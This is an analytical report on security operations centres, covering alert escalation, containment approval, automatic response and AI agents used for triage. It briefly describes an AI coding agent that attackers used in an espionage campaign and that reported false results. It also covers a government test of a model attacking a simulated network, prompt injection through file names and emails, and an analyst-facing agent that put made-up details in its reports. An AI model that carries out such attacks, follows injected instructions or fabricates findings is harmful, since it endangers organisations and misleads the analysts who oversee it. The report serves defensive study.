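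Capita's target was to respond to 95% of P2 alerts within one hour, but a much slower response might have been enough. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *UK's ICO issues a 14 million fine for poor data security*, the ICO thought that isolating the device within four hours would probably have stopped the intruder from gaining higher privileges. Capita's target was ordinary, since the 16 other SOC services the ICO looked at had targets for similar alerts of between 15 minutes and four hours, with an average of about 68 minutes.

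### Lost context and wrong ratings

Analysts can also lose information when they hand over a case. Suppose an analyst phones the payroll clerk, confirms she is at home, and goes off shift without writing it down. The next analyst either repeats the call or assumes the clerk is travelling and closes the case. It is hard to say how often this happens, but most of the correct verdicts in Moosmann and colleagues' test came without a correct reason. A colleague who receives a correct verdict with a poor explanation has to repeat much of the investigation.

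An incident rated too low gets too long a timer and too few people. Nelson and colleagues call estimating an incident's magnitude one of the most challenging parts of the response, partly because the team has to look beyond the machines it already knows about. Signs of an attack may be clearer in its later stages, when its impact may also be much larger.

Rating incidents too high also causes problems. In the worked example from the previous section, nearly all the alerts that tier 1 passes on are harmless. If each one set off a phone call, managers would soon stop answering. An organisation that lowers its threshold for escalation in response to missed incidents needs enough people to take the extra calls.

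### A night-time intrusion, minute by minute

The following timeline is invented, and its durations are assumptions. An intruder gets into a clerk's laptop at 02:00. The only analyst on duty has other alerts to deal with first and needs approval to isolate a machine.

| Time | What happens | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The intruder starts a program on the laptop | |
| 02:02 | The SIEM raises a high-priority alert | 2 |
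| 02:17 | The analyst reaches the alert in the queue | 15 |
| 02:37 | The analyst finishes triage and phones the on-call lead, who doesn't answer | 20 |
| 02:39 | The analyst tries the lead again | 2 |
| 02:54 | After 15 minutes, the analyst phones the response team's manager, who answers | 15 |
| 02:59 | The manager has heard the evidence and approves isolation | 5 |
| 03:01 | The endpoint tool cuts the laptop off | 2 |

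The response takes 61 minutes, of which software accounts for four and waiting, reading and talking account for the other 57. Nobody in this example is careless. The analyst triages the alert at a reasonable pace and follows NIST's rule for unanswered calls exactly.

If the lead had answered the first call, the laptop would have been offline at 02:44. If the alert had also not waited in the queue, the laptop would have been offline at 02:29. Isolating it any earlier would have required faster triage or a change in who may approve the isolation. If the analyst had been allowed to isolate the laptop on finding the alert credible, it could have been offline by 02:39 even with the original queue.

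### How fast intruders move

Breakout time is the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised system to another. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that the average breakout time for criminal intruders was 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest was 27 seconds. It says the average was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, the intruder began stealing data within four minutes of first gaining access.

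In the timeline above, an average intruder would reach a second machine at 02:29, while the analyst was still doing triage. The fastest would have done so before the alert existed. Even in the best case, with no queue and everyone answering the phone, a response that needs human approval only matches the average intruder's time. A typical intruder may also be faster than the average, because a few slow intrusions can raise an average considerably. CrowdStrike's announcement gives no median, so it's impossible to tell how large this effect is.

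The figures also suggest that the one-hour target for high-priority alerts is too long. The ICO's notice on Capita cites an earlier CrowdStrike estimate of 1 hour 58 minutes for the average breakout. A SOC that met a one-hour target would usually have responded before an intruder broke out at that speed, but with a breakout time of 29 minutes, it can meet the target every time and still respond too late.

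Being late makes the response harder, but does not necessarily mean losing the network. Isolating the clerk's laptop at 02:20 might have ended the incident, whereas at 03:01 the team also has to find the second machine, and perhaps a third. An intruder on two machines has not yet stolen the payroll database, though, and at Capita more than seven days passed between the first alert and the theft of data. Breakout time leaves out intruders who never reached a second machine, including any whom defenders stopped on the first. It therefore describes only intrusions in which the defence had already failed once, and does not measure how often that happens.

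In many criminal attacks, one group breaks in and a second group uses the access, often to deploy ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident response business Mandiant, reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. At the 2022 median, a minor malware alert at 02:00 could often wait until morning.

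The hand-off time fell because the first group increasingly installs the second group's malware or connection as part of the original infection, so no meeting or sale is needed after the break-in. A ransomware operator is not necessarily at the keyboard 22 seconds after the break-in, and Kutscher urges defenders to use any time left before that person starts work to clean up the infection.

Attackers got in through an earlier compromise in only 10% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, so the median hand-off time doesn't apply to most intrusions. It matters more for ransomware, where the share was 30%, double the 2024 figure.

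Kutscher advises treating routine malware alerts as high-priority signs of a second intrusion to come. This makes sense for a single alert, but a SOC that already leaves most of its queue unread cannot prioritize every malware alert unless it cleans up some infections automatically, hires more analysts, or responds more slowly to something else.

Both companies sell incident response services and benefit when customers believe that attacks are getting faster. Their figures also come from intrusions they saw themselves, which may differ from those elsewhere. The direction of the trend is more credible than the exact numbers, and CrowdStrike's 27 seconds is a single extreme case.

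### Intrusions that last for months

Other intruders move slowly to avoid detection. The median dwell time reported by Mandiant, meaning how long an intruder is present before anyone detects them, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025. Kutscher attributes the rise to intruders getting better at evading defences. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

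| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | 2025 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time (CrowdStrike, criminal intruders) | First system compromised | Intruder reaches another system | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest |
| Hand-off time (Mandiant, criminal groups) | First group gets in | Second group receives the access | 22 seconds, median |
| Dwell time (Mandiant, all intrusions) | Intruder gets in | Someone detects the intruder | 14 days, median |
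| Dwell time (Mandiant, espionage and North Korean IT workers) | Intruder gets in | Someone detects the intruder | 122 days, median |

Faster escalation would do little about an intruder who has gone four months without setting off an alert. Someone has to notice the intrusion first, such as a threat hunter who finds an odd connection or a manager who wonders why a remote employee never turns on a camera. In these cases, an investigation that takes three days instead of three hours can still be useful. Acting too fast can even hurt, since the team may want to watch the intruder to find every foothold. Nelson and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because the intruder can compromise more systems while the team watches.

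Slow investigations depend on old records. Some intruders plant malware on routers and other network devices that can't run the usual endpoint tools. Kutscher reports that one such program, BRICKSTORM, stayed in networks for nearly 400 days in some cases. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, so the entries that would show how the intruder got in are deleted long before anyone investigates.

Dwell time ends at detection, before escalation begins, so a median of 14 days doesn't mean defenders have 14 days to respond. A criminal group may have taken what it wanted on the first day. Organisations therefore need to contain some intrusions within minutes of the first alert, and they also need people with the time and the logs to find intrusions that alerts missed.

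### What AI adds to an attacker's speed

CrowdStrike says AI has accelerated attacks, with examples such as a criminal group that used AI-generated scripts to steal passwords faster. It also reports an 89% rise in activity by attackers who use AI, but does not estimate how much of the drop in breakout time is due to AI. The first group in a criminal hand-off can install the second group's malware without AI. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and blames the vast majority of successful intrusions on basic human and systemic failures. This assessment is somewhat more credible because Mandiant also sells AI-powered defence.

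Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) gives the most detailed public account of a case from that year. It describes a campaign by GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, making thousands of requests, often several per second.

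The attackers had a human in the loop too. People stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign, for instance to approve the use of stolen passwords to reach further machines. Breakout time measures how long attackers take to reach those machines, so an AI that worked in seconds could still be delayed while it waited for approval. The AI also reported false results, including passwords that did not work, and people had to check its findings. Anthropic published no breakout times, and no technical traces that other defenders could have used to verify its account.

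Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, show how far a model can get without such approvals. The institute builds simulated networks for practising attacks, called network ranges. One range requires 32 steps, from first exploration to control of a whole corporate network. In the institute's April 2026 evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

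The simulated network had no active defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alerts. A real SOC might have caught the model early if an analyst had opened the alert. The results are also measured in steps, not minutes, so they can't be compared with the 29-minute average. But they suggest that an attack may no longer need a person directing it between steps. If criminals spend some of those 29 minutes reading output and deciding what to try next, AI could bring the average closer to the minimum without making any single step faster.

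## Who may approve containment

In the night-time example, the analyst spent 22 minutes getting permission to isolate one laptop. Organisations accept such delays because containment also does damage. If the response team takes the payroll system offline, nobody gets paid, just as if the intruder had shut it down. The outage may be worth it if the intrusion is real, but if the alert was a false positive, the response team has caused the only harm.

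A company has to decide in advance who may approve containment, because the person who sees an intrusion rarely knows what an outage would disrupt. An analyst reading the logs may not know, for example, that the pay run is due on Thursday, but the finance director does.

### Dividing the authority

Nelson and colleagues recommend giving everyone who has a task in incident response the authority to do it. Neither NIST revision offers a sample division of that authority, so the one below is invented for the payroll company.

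| Role | May order alone | Must ask first about |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Isolating an ordinary laptop, disabling an ordinary account | Servers and administrator accounts |
| Incident lead | Isolating a server that the business can spare for a day, disabling an administrator account | Systems the business cannot run without |
| System owner | Taking their own system offline | Systems that other departments rely on |
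| Executive | Shutting down a critical service or the whole network | Nothing |
| Outside provider | Whatever the contract lists | Everything else |

System owners' authority is the hardest to define. Nelson and colleagues say that owners may have valuable insights into priorities and need regular updates, but this role falls short of a veto. An owner with a veto over every action could delay the response by being unavailable, and has a reason to keep the system running. In 2012, Cichonski and colleagues suggested consulting the IT staff who run a system about whether to disconnect it, since they usually understand it best.

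Outside providers have gained authority. Cichonski and colleagues observed that organisations often refused to let a provider make decisions such as disconnecting a web server. Instead, they described the provider sending evidence and recommendations to the customer's own team, which made the decision. Revision 3 leaves the provider's authority to the contract, which should also set limits, such as on deactivating a service immediately. A provider may spot an attack sooner because it can compare events across customers, but it knows less about which systems a customer can do without. An intruder who breaks into the provider could also exploit its privileged access to customers' systems.

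Sophos' *MDR threat response* describes three levels of authority that the security company offers customers of its managed detection and response (MDR) service. Under "Notify Only", its staff report what they see but can't contain anything. Under "Collaborate", they investigate but need the customer's written authorisation before they respond. Under "Authorize", they contain the threat and tell the customer afterwards, so the customer is not in the loop, although a person at Sophos may be.

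### Choosing a strategy before the incident

Cichonski and colleagues list six criteria for choosing a containment strategy. The table applies them to two options in the payroll case, and all its details are assumptions.

| Criterion | Isolate the clerk's laptop | Take the payroll system offline |
|---|---|---|
| Potential damage and theft | The intruder loses one foothold | The intruder loses access to everyone's pay records |
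| Need to preserve evidence | The laptop stays on, so its memory survives | Staff must copy the server's memory before shutting it down |
| Service availability | One clerk cannot work | The company cannot pay anyone |
| Time and resources | Two minutes for one analyst | An hour for several administrators |
| Effectiveness | Partial, if the intruder has reached other machines | Full for the pay records, none for other systems |
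| Duration | Until staff rebuild the laptop | Four hours, as an emergency measure |

The criteria conflict, and the guide doesn't weight them. Taking payroll offline would protect the pay records but make the service unavailable. An organisation has to decide which risks it will accept, and Cichonski and colleagues want it to do so before an incident. They recommend a separate strategy for each major type of incident, because malware that arrives by email calls for different measures from a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a service with traffic.

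Deciding in advance saves time and probably improves the decision. At 02:54 the manager in the night-time example had only the analyst's summary to go on, but in a daytime meeting could have asked the finance director what an hour without payroll would cost. Cichonski and colleagues add that standard responses should reduce the mistakes people make under stress.

An organisation can decide only so much in advance. Nelson and colleagues say it is impossible to write detailed procedures for every situation and suggest covering the most common types of incident. A strategy can also go out of date, for example when a spare server starts processing payments.

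### Automatic containment in Revision 3

Revision 3 separates recommendations, which an organisation should follow, from considerations, which it should think about following. Its entry on containment has one recommendation and two considerations.

An organisation should consider configuring its technology to perform some containment automatically, such as quarantining malware, moving a compromised machine to an isolated network, or halting an infected container (a packaged program that runs separately from others on the same server). It should also consider authorising third parties, such as its internet or cloud provider, to contain certain incidents automatically on its behalf. For example, a large DDoS attack can fill the organisation's internet connection before its own equipment can filter anything.

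Revision 3 recommends letting incident handlers choose and carry out containment manually, "instead of or in addition to" the automatic measures. An organisation can therefore follow this recommendation without automating any containment, but not if it automates all containment and leaves its handlers no manual controls.

Nelson and colleagues do not say that a person must approve an automatic action beforehand. Their examples for an organisation's own technology each affect one file, machine or container, and none resembles shutting down payroll. But these are only examples, and the text sets no limit on what software may contain on its own.

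### Inside an approval gate

An organisation can also automate the action but have the software wait for a person's approval, at a point called an approval gate in a SOAR playbook. *Building a SOAR playbook for user initiated approval of automation*, by the SIEM and SOAR vendor Splunk, divides the gate into four steps, in which the playbook formats a message, shows it to the approver with a yes-or-no choice, reads the answer and acts on it.

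What the approver sees depends on the playbook's author. Elastic's *waitForApproval*, which documents a feature still in preview, gives an example message for isolating a machine. It reads "Approve isolation for", followed by the machine's name, and offers two buttons, Approve and Decline. An approver who doesn't recognise the name has to guess, or look up whose machine it is and what set off the alert. Splunk's *Require user input using the Prompt block* explains how to insert case data into the message and add questions that the approver must answer before the playbook continues. A playbook's author could use one to check whether anyone has phoned the machine's user.

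The approval step also has to verify who is responding. Splunk can email a link to someone outside the SOC, such as a network administrator, but warns against approving sensitive actions, like quarantining a machine, through links that require no login. Elastic can post approve and reject links in Slack, a workplace chat service. Elastic warns in its documentation against doing this for "destructive, production-impacting, or hard-to-reverse" work, yet its own example of isolating a machine posts to Slack.

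Addressing an approval request to the wrong role can disable the approval step. Splunk lets a playbook author send the request to whoever started the playbook. If software started it, there is no person to ask, so the step fails without sending a request.

In Splunk, an administrator assigns approvers to each asset, a device or service that the platform can control. Actions that only read information run immediately. Any other action goes to the primary approvers, and any one of them can stop it by refusing. If too few approve in time, the request goes to the secondary approvers with a new time limit and, if too few of them approve in time, to executives.

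By default, each group has 60 minutes for a high-severity case, 12 hours for medium and 24 hours for low, according to Splunk's *Configure the response times for service level agreements*. A high-severity request can therefore stay open for three hours, about six times the average breakout time that CrowdStrike reports. Administrators can shorten these periods, and should if their SOC uses the gate to stop fast intruders.

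### When nobody answers

Every approval step needs a default for when nobody responds in time. Most of the products here treat a lack of response as a refusal, including Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a security tool for laptops and servers. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes a "semi" setting, under which some or all actions on malicious files wait for approval, and a "full" setting, under which they happen immediately.

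| Product and setting | Time allowed by default | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Splunk, high severity | 60 minutes for each group | The action expires |
| Elastic | 24 hours | The approval step fails |
| Microsoft, "semi" | 7 days | Same as a refusal |
| Sophos, "Collaborate" with an extra option | Until staff have phoned every contact | Sophos acts |

Playbook authors can also choose for themselves what happens when an approver doesn't answer. *Creating a Playbook with Approval Links and Timeout Handling* (f3rz, 2025), by a Google employee writing under a username, shows how to give an approver a set time, such as five minutes, after which the playbook continues without an answer. The playbook's author decides whether the next step isolates the machine or only adds a note to the case. The security company Red Canary instead repeats an unanswered request up to six times over about 20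 hours, according to its *Actions and Playbooks FAQ*. Repeating the request improves the chance of an answer, but an answer that comes hours later is too late to prevent a breakout that takes 29 minutes.

If the system waits until someone approves containment, a false alarm can't shut anything down while the approver sleeps, but a real intruder has the rest of the night. If it instead acts when a deadline passes without a response, the intruder has only until then, but any false alarm that nobody stops in time disrupts the business. The approver in this second case is on the loop, able to stop the action but not required for it to proceed, even if the product calls the step an approval.

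Microsoft Defender originally waited for approval by default, but customers who joined from August 2020 get full automation unless they change the setting. *Automation defaults are changing* (israelcohen, 2021), posted by a Microsoft employee under a username, announced the same default for customers who had signed up for preview features. The employee wrote that Microsoft had seen thousands of cases in which fully automated customers contained threats while others stayed at high risk because approvals took so long. The employee added that detection had become more accurate and that users could now undo an action.

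Microsoft reports that customers on full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than those on lower settings. Some gap is unsurprising, since under the other settings a file stays in place if nobody answers the request to remove it. The figure doesn't account for legitimate files removed by mistake. The data is also Microsoft's own, and the two groups of customers may have differed in other ways. The undo option is a better argument for the change because it reduces the harm from mistakes.

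Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device* describes an automation that can isolate a machine without approval for a period the administrator sets. When the period ends, a user whose machine was isolated by mistake can return to work even if nobody has looked at the case, but someone has to extend a correct isolation before then.

### When to act without waiting

A simple calculation helps decide which systems need a reviewer's approval before containment. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, L the loss added by waiting for the reviewer, C the loss from containing a legitimate system, and f the share of false alarms for which the reviewer would approve containment anyway.

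Acting at once costs nothing extra if the threat is real and C if it is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Waiting costs L if the threat is real. If it is false, the reviewer still approves a share f of the time, so the expected cost of waiting is pL + (1 − p)fC. The disruption from containing a system that really is compromised is the same either way, so it drops out. Acting at once is better when it has the lower expected cost:

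(1 − p)C < pL + (1 − p)fC

which rearranges to

pL > (1 − p)(1 − f)C

The left side is the expected loss from the delay, and the right side is what the reviewer is expected to save by stopping false alarms. The table compares a laptop with a payment system, assuming p = 0.9, L = $200,000 and f = 0.2 for both.

| | Laptop | Payment system |
|---|---|---|
| C (assumed) | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Expected loss from the delay, pL | $180,000 | $180,000 |
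| Expected saving from review, (1 − p)(1 − f)C | $4,000 | $400,000 |
| Total expected cost of acting at once | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Total expected cost of waiting | $181,000 | $280,000 |
| Better choice | Act | Wait |

With the same evidence and reviewer, the software should isolate the laptop immediately but ask before acting on the payment system. With these values of L and f, acting at once is better when p is above about 17% for the laptop and about 95% for the payment system.

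Even 17% is far above the probability that a raw alert is real, which was only about 1% in the earlier worked example. At that rate, it would be wrong to isolate even a laptop before a person or an automated system has triaged the alert.

The rule also helps with a disagreement about whether isolating a machine should need approval. Kale, a security engineer writing for the professional body ISC2 in 2026, thinks AI agents should probably need approval to do it. The security company Kaspersky leaves manual approval off by default in its product, but its *Configuring manual approval of response actions* recommends turning it on for network isolation. Nelson and colleagues list moving a compromised machine to an isolated network as an action to consider automating. The policy should depend on the machine, because "isolate a machine" covers both the clerk's laptop and the payment server.

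The loss from waiting, L, is probably larger for the payment system than for the laptop, because an intruder there can do more harm in an hour. If L were above about $444,000, acting at once would be better for the payment system too. L also depends on how fast the reviewer is, so a company that cuts its approval time from an hour to five minutes lowers L, which makes human review worthwhile for more actions.

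### What the rule omits

The rule assumes that the reviewer always approves containment when the threat is real. Suppose instead that the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of real threats, and that each rejection leads to a $10 million loss because nobody contains the intruder. Both numbers are assumptions. For the payment system, the expected loss from waiting is then

0.9 × (0.95 × $200,000 + 0.05 × $10 million) = $621,000

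This is more than the $400,000 that review is expected to save, so acting at once becomes the better choice. An error rate of about 2.5% would be enough to make it so. If silence counts as refusal, unanswered requests also belong in this error rate. An approver who sleeps through one request in 20 then does as much damage as one who misjudges one in 20.

The result also depends on whether p is accurate. Suppose a detection tool reports 99% confidence when only 90% of the alerts are real threats. A company following the rule would shut down the payment system at once when it should have waited. The same error would not change the decision about the laptop. Checking the tool's confidence against the outcomes of past alerts would help, but a company may have too few alerts on its payment system to tell 90% from 99%.

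The formula also leaves out the need to preserve evidence. The *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Cichonski et al.) advises taking a snapshot of a suspect system as soon as possible, before staff alter it. Shutting a machine down erases its memory, and disconnecting it can trigger malware that wipes the disk. But waiting gives the intruder more time to delete logs. Losing evidence matters most when the case may go to court or the team still doesn't know how the intruder got in.

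Finally, some of the harm falls on outsiders. Cichonski and colleagues warn that an organisation may be liable if it knowingly leaves a system compromised and the intruder uses it to attack others. They say organisations should watch an intruder only in a sandbox, an isolated environment set up for the purpose, and should discuss even that with their legal department first. L should include this liability, so a company that counts only its own stolen data will set L too low. Containment can also hurt outsiders. If the $5 million for the payment system covers only the company's own lost business, it leaves out the harm to customers of a pharmacy that cannot take card payments that afternoon.

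## How AI-native defence investigates and acts

Under the cost rule in the last section, software should isolate the clerk's laptop without waiting for anyone, but only once triage has raised the probability of a real intrusion from about 1% to more than 17%. An analyst does that triage in the older model, but AI-native defence gives it to software, so one system may both investigate the alert and act on what it finds.

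That system is often an AI agent that runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. The model picks a tool, such as a log search, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model has enough information to write up the case.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* documents one such agent, the Companion, in unusual detail. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in the university SOC described earlier and built the agent, which they let their more experienced colleagues use on real tickets from late April 2026. The Companion investigates but cannot act. The following walk-through shows how a similar agent that can also act would handle the payroll alert, whose details are invented.

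### One alert, step by step

The agent retrieves the ticket and reads it, which is a tier 1 analyst's first task. A SOAR playbook also starts from the alert, but it uses only the fields its author named, such as the account and the source address. An LLM can also use the rest of the text, including a note from the day shift that the clerk had asked for a new password, but it can misread that text. One university ticket linked to a public page about a piece of malware to explain why the detection rule existed, and the Companion reported the malware as if it had been found on the machine.

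The agent then needs possible explanations. The clerk may be abroad and mistyping her new password. An intruder may be guessing passwords, or may already control her office laptop and be trying old passwords saved on it. Each explanation predicts different records: a leave entry in the calendar, similar failures on other accounts, or a strange program on the laptop. Analysts form such hypotheses from experience. A playbook's author must anticipate them all, and any case that fits none of the playbook's branches goes to a person. The Companion uses a common design called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning about what information is missing and calling a tool to get it, with no separate step for listing hypotheses.

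To test the hypotheses, the agent queries logs and asset records. A typical university ticket takes four kinds of lookup, each of which depends on the one before:

1. Threat-intelligence services show whether an outside address has a bad reputation.
2. The SIEM shows which internal address communicated with it.
3. The network's address records show which device was using that internal address at the time.
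4. A device register shows who owns the device.

Analysts used to spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and waiting for results, and only a small part of it making the final judgement. A playbook could run the same four lookups, but always in the order its author chose. The agent can choose a different next step when a result is unexpected. In the payroll case, the calendar shows that the clerk is at home, so the agent checks her laptop next and finds the unknown program.

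An agent can only use the records it can access. On 12 of the 108 tickets in the study, the Companion's tools returned nothing useful, and the analyst had to identify the device, the user or the content of the traffic by hand.

Next the agent gives a verdict, which replaces the analyst's decision to close the case or pass it on. The Companion classifies each case as benign, uncertain or malicious. Other designs add a confidence score. *CyberAId* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for banks in which specialised agents score their findings. A coordinating agent uses the scores to resolve conflicting findings, and ambiguous cases are candidates for escalation to a person. Unlike a playbook's fixed rule, an LLM may give different answers to the same input on different days. Its confidence scores also need checking against past outcomes, as a detection tool's do.

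When the agent acts, it takes over from the incident lead and from whoever approves containment. Its tools determine what it can do. The Companion's tools can only read, so a failed run wastes an investigation but changes nothing on the network. In the payroll case, the agent uses its tools to isolate an ordinary laptop and disable an ordinary account. It has no tool for taking the payroll system offline, so it messages the finance director. Fatouros and colleagues propose a similar division, in which agents block known threats without approval but need it for severe actions that are hard to reverse. Their work is an EU-funded position paper, and they have not yet tested the system in its planned financial uses.

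Unlike a playbook, the agent chooses its action during the incident, from a permitted list. In an attack called prompt injection, intruders hide instructions in text the agent reads, such as file names and email subjects, and the model may follow them. If that happens, the list still limits the agent if it is built into the tools, but may not if it exists only in the model's instructions.

Finally, the agent writes the case record, which analysts would otherwise write themselves. A playbook can log the steps it ran, but the reasons for them are in its author's head or in separate documentation. The Companion drafts a report in the SOC's usual format and stores every query with its raw result. The draft can still contain made-up details. One draft listed a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any tool's output, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where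 it came from. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* also cites a study by Kramer and colleagues, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries an LLM wrote alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong.

The analysts wanted evidence they could check at a glance. At first the Companion reported its lookups as text, and analysts used it on only three tickets in more than four weeks. The researchers then made it attach a screenshot of each page it had consulted, without changing how it investigated, and analysts used it on 105 tickets over the next nine weeks. The model handles only text and cannot fabricate a screenshot, so analysts no longer had to repeat each lookup to trust it.

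### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

Microsoft sells a product that does act, called automatic attack disruption. It is part of Defender XDR, which combines signals from a customer's computers, email, user accounts and cloud applications. According to Microsoft, the software links these signals into one incident, identifies the accounts and machines the attacker is using, and contains them while the attack is still going on. It acts on the combined evidence of an attack, such as a ransomware campaign or payment fraud from a compromised account, not on a single bad file or address.

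The Companion uses one general-purpose language model at a time. Attack disruption uses many specialised models, including decision trees, neural networks and small language models, which Microsoft trains partly on its customers' past incidents. They choose from a short list of actions:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Contain device | Blocks communication with a suspicious machine |
| Contain IP address (preview) | Blocks an address that belongs to a machine Defender doesn't manage |
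| Isolate device (preview) | Cuts off most of a machine's network traffic for a limited time, but leaves it connected to security services |
| Disable user | Suspends the account in the company's directory |
| Contain user | Stops the account from being used against protected machines, but leaves it active in the directory |

In the payroll case, the software could disable the clerk's account and isolate her laptop. Isolating the server that runs payroll would shut down payroll, even though the action isn't labelled that way.

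With SOAR, the customer's own engineer decides what triggers containment, whereas with attack disruption Microsoft decides and the customer's main control is a list of exclusions. An administrator can exclude user accounts, IP addresses and groups of devices, though Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against it. Excluding a group of devices also switches off automated investigation for them. To opt out of automatic disruption entirely, a customer has to open a support case and explain why. This arrangement fits the definition of AI-native defence used here.

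The settings can mislead a customer who wants a human in the loop. Under the "semi" setting, actions on malicious files can wait for approval, but Microsoft states in its configuration instructions that attack disruption still acts on those devices without manual approval. An administrator has to choose "no automated response" to prevent attack disruption from containing a group of devices.

To undo an action, an analyst opens the incident, selects the account or device and chooses to enable or release it. Microsoft has a status column, in preview, that shows whether each containment measure is still in force. The older action log shows only what the software did, so an analyst reading it could mistake a released account for a blocked one. Other software can also undo containment by accident. Microsoft warns that a script some companies run to regularly re-enable all current employees' accounts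 could reactivate an account during an attack.

Microsoft says it maintains confidence of 99% or higher for containment actions. It defines confidence as detector precision, the share of detections that are real attacks. At exactly 99%, one containment in 100 would affect a legitimate user or machine. Under the last section's assumptions, that precision would justify acting at once even on the payment system, where the threshold was about 95%.

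The figure comes from production data across Microsoft's customers, so it may not hold for one company's unusual server. Microsoft also decides which hits were real, partly using the output of its own machine-learning models. Precision does not count missed attacks, so a detector that fired only on the most obvious ransomware could reach 99% and miss nearly everything else.

### What trials have measured

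More published research covers AI that assists analysts than AI that acts alone. *Beyond the Hype* (2025), by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group, reports a randomised trial of 148 people in SOC and incident-response roles. They investigated two simulated alerts, one about unauthorised access to cloud storage and one about failed logins. One group used Dropzone AI, a commercial AI investigator, while the control group used standard tools from Amazon and Microsoft, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025). Researchers scored the answers against ideal responses modelled by experts. Participants with AI finished 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate.

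Dropzone AI supported the project. The Cloud Security Alliance says the company did not influence the findings, according to IT Brief New Zealand, a trade news site. But the Alliance also announced the work as a joint report with Dropzone AI (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). Random assignment and prepared answers make the result more credible than a customer survey, although it applies to alerts already escalated, not to a tier 1 queue.

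Microsoft ran a similar trial of its Security Copilot assistant in 2023 with 149 novice analysts. Ndichu and colleagues report that those with the assistant were 25.9% faster and 7% more accurate. The gain was 46.2% for summarising an incident. Participants knew whether they had the assistant, Microsoft was evaluating its own product, and no outside group has repeated the trial. The assistant used GPT-4, which is several generations old, so the results may not reflect how current assistants perform.

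The university study used real tickets, but its baseline is weaker because nobody had timed the analysts before the Companion was introduced. The researchers relied on the analysts' own estimates instead.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the Companion | Own estimate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, or up to an hour for a novel ticket |
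| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for a routine ticket, 20 to 30 for a complex one |

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* uses these figures and follow-up interviews to estimate a saving of 30% to 50%. The measured times include interruptions, so the true saving could be larger. But analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion, and may have picked easy ones that would have gone quickly anyway. A5's times show no clear saving unless most of the 19 tickets were complex. The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research funded the study, so no vendor had a stake in it, but the researchers had built the tool they were evaluating.

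Analysts who have a choice seem to want help understanding an alert more than they want a verdict. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months. The analysts and one of the researchers worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' networks. About 31% of the queries asked the model to explain, analyse or write computer commands, and 22% asked it to write or edit text. Analysts mostly used it to make sense of evidence, and rarely to make high-stakes decisions. CSIRO, the Australian research agency that led the work, adds in its *AI cybersecurity study* that they preferred evidence and context that supported their own decisions. The research did not measure whether the answers made investigations faster or more accurate.

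| Study | Design | Sample | Baseline | Who paid or took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Randomised trial, two simulated alerts | 148 practitioners | Standard cloud security tools | Dropzone AI supported it |
| Microsoft's Copilot trial | Randomised trial, unblinded | 149 novices | Control group | Microsoft |
| *It is Not Yet Another Tool* | Field study | 6 analysts, 108 tickets | Analysts' own estimates | US government research funders |
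| Singh and colleagues | Analysis of logged queries | 45 analysts, 3,090 queries | None | CSIRO and eSentire staff |

Even the best of these gains would not clear the queue in the earlier worked example, where a team of ten could open 180 of its 1,000 daily alerts at 20 minutes each. If AI cut the time per alert by 45% to 61%, the team could open about 330 to 460, still less than half. To get through the rest, the SOC would need either far fewer alerts or software that closes some of them without human review. This is probably the strongest practical argument for taking people out of routine triage, and it means that the accuracy of the software's verdicts matters more than the analyst time it saves.

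### Agreement with analysts is not accuracy

The university study is the best source here for comparing an agent's verdicts with analysts' on live tickets. Analysts reused at least part of the Companion's text on 91% of tickets, but kept its verdict on only 67% and its recommendation on 69%. On 34 tickets they deleted its recommended action and recommended none, often leaving the rest of the report almost untouched. The high rate of reuse therefore shows that analysts found the evidence useful, even where they rejected the conclusion.

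The published counts are enough to work out how the verdicts compared:

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The 67% is not an accuracy score. Of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as benign, 15 were for connections through a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that can make a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often set these up, but the Companion had no record of this. The analysts were probably right, but if an intruder had used the same service, "uncertain" would have been the better answer.

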